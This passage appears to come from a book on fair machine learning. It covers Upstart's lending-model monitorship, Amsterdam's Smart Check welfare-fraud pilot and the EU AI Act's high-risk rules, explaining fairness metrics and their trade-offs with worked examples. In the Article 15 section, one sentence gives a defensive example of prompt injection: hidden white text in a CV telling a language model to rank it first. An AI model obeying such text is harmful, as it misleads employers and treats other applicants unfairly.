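Upstart told National Mortgage News, in *Upstart says it's improving its AI models*, that unequal approval rates were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". The monitor agreed that such disparities are common in credit models. But this only explains why a model might fail the first step. The third step is about whether the lender could use a less discriminatory model.

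The monitor also checked for close proxies, inputs that are useful to a model solely or largely because they stand in for a protected characteristic. The law treats using one as intentional discrimination, even if no group ends up worse off. The monitor found no evidence of close proxies for race, national origin or sex. Age was harder to test because some inputs, such as the year of an applicant's last degree, predicted well whether someone was 62 or older. The monitor therefore trained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, so that these inputs could no longer help by distinguishing the two groups. They still improved predictions in at least one group, so they were not just proxies for age. The tests could not rule out that the model had combined several harmless inputs into a proxy.

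### Training and comparing the alternatives

For the second step, the monitor assumed that predicting defaults and early repayments was a legitimate business need, and it did most of its work on the third step.

The monitor's software picked a subset of Upstart's inputs, tuned the settings that control how the model learns, trained a new version, and calculated its prediction error and disparities. It repeated this for many subsets, using an optimised search because there were too many to try them all. Many versions have both a higher prediction error and a worse impact ratio than some other version, so nobody would choose them. Among the rest, a better impact ratio means lower accuracy, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

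To protect other groups, the monitor also required that an alternative not push another group's ratio below 0.90 or significantly worsen one that was already below it. Small losses above that threshold were acceptable. In the monitor's example, a ban on all losses would rule out an alternative that raises Black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88, because it lowers women's from 0.99 to 0.98.

Two versions stood out, which Relman Colfax called Model 2 and Model 4. This is how they compared with Upstart's existing model:

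| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Error points are Upstart's own unit, and the public report does not define them. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so both alternatives would have raised its direct income. Its partners would have borne the losses and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

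The profit figures are probably too pessimistic, because they are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which makes every departure from them look like a mistake. In a test on past borrowers, the existing model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 was the closest.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to later versions.

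### The dispute over lost accuracy

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on whether a loss like Model 2's 4.8 points was acceptable. There was little legal guidance on the question. Under the commentary to Regulation B at the time, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means, and no court had applied that test to a comparison of machine-learning models.

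Both sides started from the same test. Upstart's past loans are split into five parts, or folds. The software trains a model on four folds, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has had a turn. The invented figures below show why the same results can support opposite conclusions:

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 970 | 985 | 1,000 | 1,015 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
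| Alternative's error | 974 | 991 | 1,004 | 1,021 | 1,035 | 1,005 |

In Upstart's comparison, the alternative model is worse on every fold, by 4 to 6 points, so the loss is small but almost certainly real.

The monitor looked at how much the existing model's error varies. In this example, the average error has a standard error of about 10.6 points, so another set of loans could easily have given an average of 990 or 1,010. Upstart was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, so the monitor argued that an alternative only 5 points worse would serve its needs as well. For Upstart's real model, the standard error was 10 points, which put Model 2 within the acceptable range and Model 4 outside it.

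Upstart's comparison is the better statistical test of whether one model is less accurate than another, but using it as the legal standard creates a problem. Upstart's developers had tuned the existing model to minimise this particular error, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that if any measurable loss disqualifies an alternative, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one, and even an elaborate testing programme risks becoming "window-dressing".

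The monitor's rule has a weakness too, because the standard error depends on how the lender runs the test. Upstart normally used at least 15 folds. Doing so here would have cut the acceptable loss from 10 points to about 5, which the monitor considered too narrow, and Model 2 would only just have passed. It seems odd that measuring error more thoroughly should weaken a lender's duty to be fair to applicants.

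Neither method directly measures what an extra point of error costs. Some lenders instead set a fixed limit, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure, and they might reasonably use the same limit they use to decide when to rebuild an old model. A lender that tolerates a 5% decline for its own convenience has little basis for calling the same decline unacceptable when it would help Black applicants. Upstart replied that it isn't a bank and that its business is selling the most accurate predictions it can to investors who are very sensitive to errors. It did have its own limit, since it usually ignored improvements of less than 1 point as not worth the cost of an update, and by that standard 4.8 points is not trivial.

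In the end Upstart adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold and disparity tests before every update. It also said it had developed a better search technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use the technique to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well the technique worked.

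### Can an equally accurate model be fairer?

If two models are equally accurate and one has a smaller disparity, the dispute over tolerances disappears. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from group B, of whom 40 would repay. One model approves 25 of those 40 and 5 of the 60 who would default, making 15 + 5 = 20 mistakes. Another approves 32 who would repay and 12 who would default, making 8 + 12 = 20 mistakes. Both models are 80% accurate for group B, but the first approves 30 people and the second approves 44. If the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A with either model, switching to the second raises the impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.73.

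Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Rudin's case for interpretable models relies on it too.

The monitorship produced some evidence of this in real lending data. When Relman Colfax compared only predictions of default, ignoring early repayment, Model 2 did as well as the existing model at every level of risk. In another experiment, the monitor trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on held-out loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it beat the baseline on two of the five parts of the data. This suggests that a clear difference in performance during development can almost disappear within months.

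That experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. The monitor used a simplified model and chose which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans, so the alternative's design drew on some information from the period it was tested on. As in nearly all research of this kind, the data also cover only people who got loans. If Upstart's older models wrongly rejected people who would have repaid, the test doesn't measure how well either the existing model or the alternative would identify them.

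Two equally accurate models can also differ in how much they cost the lender. In the example above, the second model approves seven more people who repay and seven more who default, and a default usually costs a lender far more than a good loan earns. Model 4 similarly turned away fewer people who would have repaid but missed more of those who would default. Borrowers can be hurt as well, since a loan they can't repay damages their credit. Some researchers dispute that making a model fairer has to reduce its accuracy, but in the monitor's experience it commonly does.

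### Washington drops the doctrine

In its final report, the monitor asked regulators to say how lenders should search for alternatives and how much accuracy they should give up. After that report, Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 instead directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

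On 13 November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and in April 2026 adopted the rule as proposed. The regulation now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the bureau argues that ECOA lacks the wording that provides for such claims in some other anti-discrimination laws. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently accepted these claims for 50 years.

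It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Legal Defense Fund, one of the two groups in the Upstart agreement, is representing them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

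During the impasse, Upstart proposed another way to reduce disparities, a special purpose credit program that would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two groups declined to collaborate on it or endorse it. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders face new prohibitions and restrictions on such programs, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

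### What lenders still have reason to test

Some states still enforce the doctrine. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, and that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The dispute with Upstart began over the same sort of information about colleges. Earnest agreed to set up a programme of fair-lending tests and report on its compliance. A lender that dropped its tests because of the federal rule could face the same allegation from a state.

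More states may follow. Fourteen attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in federal court. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

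That objection would clearly apply to a lender that set a lower pass mark for one race, but less clearly to a search like the one at Upstart. The monitor used estimates of race to choose between models, but no model took race as an input, and each would treat two applicants with identical data the same way. A court could still object to choosing a model for its racial results, so lenders now face some legal risk whether or not they search.

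The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB cannot change that by rewriting Regulation B. The new rule also does not permit intentional discrimination, so all lenders still need to check for close proxies for protected traits.

Upstart separately tests whether its model predicts more defaults for a protected group than actually occur, and it also has a commercial reason to do so. A lender whose model does this turns away or overcharges people who would have repaid, and a competitor with a better model can take their business.

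## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city tried to make the model fair from the start, whereas Upstart's model was already in use when outsiders began looking for a fairer version.

The city had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

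Most of what the public knows about Smart Check comes from a June 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the data analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, covers the people involved.

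In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. An investigation can delay payments that people badly need. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy advisor to the city, more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

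The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, flag fewer people and be right about a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. In one document, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

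### The design and its critics

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. This was consistent with the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which states that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender.

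The developers chose an explainable boosting machine so that staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. It is a generalised additive model, an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends. The journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score them. But nobody can tell from the model alone how often it will wrongly flag migrants or women, because that also depends on who applies and what investigators find.

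The training data were a weaker part of the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered people whom city staff already suspected. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If staff had judged one group's applications more harshly, the model could have learned to do the same.

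The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check. In the review process the entry describes, one employee decides whether a flagged application really needs investigating, a second investigates, and a third makes the final decision.

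The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, was harder to convince. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its feedback, the city used fewer inputs and no longer included age. The council still stopped cooperating after six months, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

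The council's argument about proportionality was serious, and bias testing could not have resolved it. But Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check and doesn't mention that the council asked the city to stop.

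### Which mistakes to count

The city then had to decide what a fair result would be. Lighthouse Reports compared several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
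| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but on the fourth, the model was wrong more often when it flagged Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The city needs to investigate only the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate also requires deciding which of the other applicants had nothing to investigate.

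The drawback is that the share of applicants wrongly flagged can be the same in both groups even when people not worth investigating are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the city would call the result fair. But a Dutch applicant not worth investigating would have a 28% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 53), and a non-Dutch one a 37% chance (15 ÷ 40).

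Dutch law doesn't make the choice easy. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination, despite several sets of official guidance since 2021.

### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications it had received between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

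So leaving out nationality and gender had not prevented bias against migrants and men. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. It found roughly the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

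The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count more than others. An invented set of 1,000 past investigations shows how a common version of this works. The set contains 600 people with a Western nationality, of whom 240 (40%) were worth investigating, and 400 with a non-Western one, of whom 260 (65%) were. Across both groups the share is 50%. Each case gets a weight that brings its group to that average:

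| Past cases | Actual number | Number at 50% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.43 counts 1.43 times as much as usual. In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of cases worth investigating, so an input that only helps tell the groups apart no longer improves the model's predictions. Developers need to know people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in the table.

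The correction seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

However, the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that the gap grew after the reweighting. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

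Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned it that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. For example, if migrant applicants were half men and half women, a model might wrongly flag 10% of both Dutch and migrant applicants, but 5% of the migrant men and 15% of the migrant women. If the city corrected that, the model could still discriminate against migrant women in certain postcodes.

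### The live pilot

The city went ahead with a pilot of the model on new applications in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. This time investigations had real consequences for the applicants.

By the end, the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its bias had changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and applicants with children than those without.

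The city had also wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the model sent more people to investigators, and the share who turned out to be worth investigating was about the same as under the caseworkers. It is unclear how directly the city could compare the model with the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a human reviewed each application in parallel. According to Lighthouse Reports, however, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare their bias with the model's.

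Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating. Suppose the share was exactly half in training but only 7% among live applicants, and the two groups were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 7/93 to allow for the rarer cases gives odds of about 0.096, so an applicant at the threshold would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

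The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The developers had chosen weights to even out a gap in old investigations. If that gap was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected. The model's new bias also resembled that of the caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. That may be a coincidence, but city staff decided which of the model's flags were wrong, so their judgment affected the measurement.

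Chance could also be part of the explanation. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.25%), the women's rate would have been 22% higher. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The pilot would have needed about 3,000 men and 3,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size with a standard statistical test. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of 1,600 applications is clearly small for this purpose.

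De Koning and others on the team wanted to continue testing, and De Koning wanted to do so for about 12 months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 5,000 to 6,000 applications, enough to judge much better whether the model discriminated. But it would have meant using a possibly discriminatory model on thousands of people. De Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

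The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but also substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. A short derivation shows why such measures are hard to satisfy together.

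Suppose a model screens *N* people. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of people who are true cases. Let *t* be the share of true cases that the model selects, and *v* the share of selected people who are true cases. (The first chapter called *t* the true positive rate and *v* precision.)

1. There are *pN* true cases, and the model selects *tpN* of them.
2. These make up a share *v* of everyone it selects, so it selects *tpN*/*v* people in total.
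3. The rest are wrongly selected: *tpN*/*v* − *tpN* = *tpN* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.
4. There are (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not true cases. Dividing the wrongly selected people by this number gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

The lender in the first chapter is an easy check. There a true case is someone who would repay, and both *v* and *t* are 90% in each group. The base rate is 60% in group A and 30% in group B:

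- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 15%
- Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 4.3%

These match the rates counted directly from the lender's decisions. Since *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The lender could avoid this only by never approving anyone who would default, or by approving nobody.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in a 2017 paper on tools that predict reoffending. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores that mean the same thing in every group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3, for example, are true cases whichever group they belong to. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, the average score cannot be equal across groups both for true cases and for people who are not true cases.

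In Amsterdam's figures, the base rate was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had required a false positive rate of 30% and a precision of 65% for both groups, solving the identity for *t* shows that the model would have had to find 63% of the Dutch applicants worth investigating but only 37% of the non-Dutch ones, so a Dutch applicant with a mistake in the paperwork could complain of unequal treatment.

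The identity rules out equality on all three measures when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still reduce every gap at once. The identity therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The measures conflicted more sharply in Amsterdam because non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate and Dutch applicants had the higher false discovery rate. If the model stops flagging the least suspicious non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate falls, but their false discovery rate usually falls too. That rate was already lower than the Dutch applicants' rate, so that gap widens.

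The base rates depend on human judgment. If investigators had wrongly labelled 10 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the true base rate for that group would have been 50% instead of 60%. Every measure that relies on those labels would be wrong, and a bias test that uses the same labels could not detect the error.

### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists, giving them several versions of the model, its code and its documentation soon after they asked. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows.

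The journalists had to trust the city, which could in principle have returned false numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal city reports. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain.

Lighthouse Reports published the totals and its code, so anyone can recalculate the measures by gender, age, nationality or parenthood, before and after the reweighting. There is little sign that other researchers have done so yet. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show how the model treated migrant women, the group de Zwart was worried about.

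*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service based on five years of real decisions, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the AI systems that public bodies use for employment and welfare.

Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still states that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both claims. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project, but the entry still doesn't give the pilot's results.

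### A failed model or a successful test?

De Zwart thinks the project failed because engineers can't add fairness to a system like this. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, the deeper problem is using data about past behaviour to predict what people will do. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it.

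Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that the many procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Council members learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. IJmker also wondered whether the city could have spent the money on staff to contact people in person.

On the more favourable reading, the city tested an idea, found that it didn't work and dropped it before it could harm many people. Amsterdam had defined its goals in advance, so it could tell that the model had missed them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

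Both readings are partly right. The city caught the problem, but only in live use, after the model had passed earlier tests. A developer who had relied on the corrected test results would have introduced a model that put more people under investigation for no clear benefit. The additional investigations alone were enough reason to stop, and they are stronger evidence against Smart Check than the measured bias, which could partly be due to chance.

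After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so.

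Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to add random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. If the random checks found mistakes equally often among men and women, for instance, but staff investigated women more often, that would suggest bias in whom staff choose to investigate. Random checks would also give the city an estimate of each group's base rate that doesn't depend on whom caseworkers already suspected, which Smart Check's developers never had.

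## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the standards behind them

Amsterdam chose for itself whether to test Smart Check for bias, which measure to use and which groups to compare. The EU AI Act will make much of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, including those that private companies sell. Suppose a software company trains a tool on past job applications to score applicants from their CVs, and sells it to employers across Europe. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the employers are deployers.

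Most of the duties fall on the vendor, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Why the tool is high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed uses include some in education, credit, welfare and employment, such as software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

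Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the exceptions. A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format could qualify. But the exceptions never cover profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as performance at work. A tool that scores applicants does this, so it is high-risk however little weight an employer gives the score. In New York, by contrast, an employer can avoid the audit by giving another criterion the same weight as the score.

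Vendors classify their own systems. A vendor that decides a system for a listed use is not high-risk must write down why before selling it, register the system in an EU database and show the authorities the assessment if they ask.

### What the vendor has to build, measure and write

| Article | What the vendor builds or measures | What it writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Foreseeable risks and misuse, and the measures against them |
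| 10, data | Checks for bias, errors and gaps in the data | Where the data came from and what they should measure |
| 11, documentation | | A technical file showing that the tool meets the rules |
| 12, logging | Automatic records of the tool's operation | How employers can collect and read the logs |
| 13, information | Output that an employer can interpret | Instructions for use |
| 14, human oversight | Controls for overriding or stopping the tool | Oversight measures for the employer to take |
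| 15, accuracy | Accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions |

Risk management continues for as long as the tool is in use and covers misuse the vendor can reasonably foresee, such as an employer using a tool trained on applications for office jobs to screen nurses.

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the people and places the tool is for, so ten years of German applications may be a poor basis for a tool sold in Portugal. The vendor will probably find it hardest to state what the data should measure. A tool trained on past hiring decisions learns whom recruiters preferred, which may differ from who would have done the job well. Amsterdam's label "investigation-worthy" had the same weakness. The vendor could use later performance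 ratings instead, but these exist only for people who were hired.

The vendor must also look for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. The article does not specify a metric or threshold. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number.

Article 15 is more specific about two other problems. If the tool keeps learning after its sale, the vendor must limit feedback loops. Such a loop could arise if the tool trained on hires it had recommended. The vendor must also protect the tool, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make it fail. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white page telling a language model to rank their CV first.

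The Act lists the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Logs from a hiring tool must be good enough to reveal risks and let the vendor and employer monitor the tool. A sensible vendor would record the model version, each score and each time a recruiter overrode it. The vendor must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An applicant who asks for an explanation after eight months, as in the example in the Dun & Bradstreet chapter, could find that the vendor has lawfully deleted the record. The vendor must keep the technical file available for ten years.

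The instructions required by Article 13 are for employers, while Article 86 gives applicants their own right to an explanation. The instructions must give employers enough information to interpret the tool's output, and a score of 73 alone does not. The vendor could add that 60% of past applicants with scores between 70 and 80 passed a first interview, and list what raised or lowered this applicant's score. The instructions have to cover the tool's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". This wording allows a vendor to argue that results by sex or age are not appropriate for a hiring tool, though that will be hard to justify.

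It is also unclear how to measure whether an explanation is good enough. In a 2022 paper on the draft Act, Francesco Sovrano and colleagues concluded that such a measure should focus on risks, work for any kind of model, take account of the user's goals, and be intelligible and accessible. Engineers often check instead how closely an explanation matches the model. That check is necessary, but an explanation can match the model perfectly and still be useless to a recruiter.

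Before selling the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. For hiring software, the vendor does the assessment itself. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, only biometric systems among the listed uses currently involve outside assessors. National authorities can later demand the documentation and logs, so the first outsider to read the technical file may be an official investigating a complaint. Unlike New York, which requires an outside auditor but sets no pass mark, the Act sets requirements that a tool can fail but normally lets the vendor decide whether the tool meets them.

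### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare how the tool treats different groups, the vendor has to know which group each person belongs to. The GDPR generally bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The vendor therefore needs an exception to compare ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability. Sex and age are not special categories, so the vendor can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

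The original Act had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it. The vendor may use special-category data only as far as strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect them, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
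3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls, and the vendor documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The vendor deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The vendor's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

On a plain reading, the fourth condition stops the vendor from giving an outside auditor applicants' ethnicity. The vendor could probably still run the auditor's tests itself and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. The condition is also awkward because employers can most easily ask applicants their ethnicity, but the vendor has the model. The fifth condition suits a single correction better than a tool the vendor retrains every few months, because each version needs a new test and the old data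 may have been deleted.

Article 4a now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, so an employer can run its own bias test. It also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems if bias could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union cites tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example. The article does not require any of these additional users to look for bias. It also does not require applicants to reveal anything, so the missing data that weakened New York's audits are likely to be a problem here too.

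In a joint opinion on the draft regulation on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that finding bias can justify the use of sensitive data. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" test, which the European Commission's draft had lowered to "necessary". They also wanted use outside high-risk systems limited to cases where bias could do serious harm. The final text restores strict necessity for everyone and applies all six conditions to the new users. It deals less fully with the second concern, because many ordinary products could have some negative effect on fundamental rights. Sensitive data, such as a file of applicants' ethnicities, can leak or be misused even if a company collected it to protect them.

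The recitals explain that Article 4a should apply before the high-risk rules do, so that companies can start looking for bias while they prepare.

### Can a recruiter catch a biased tool?

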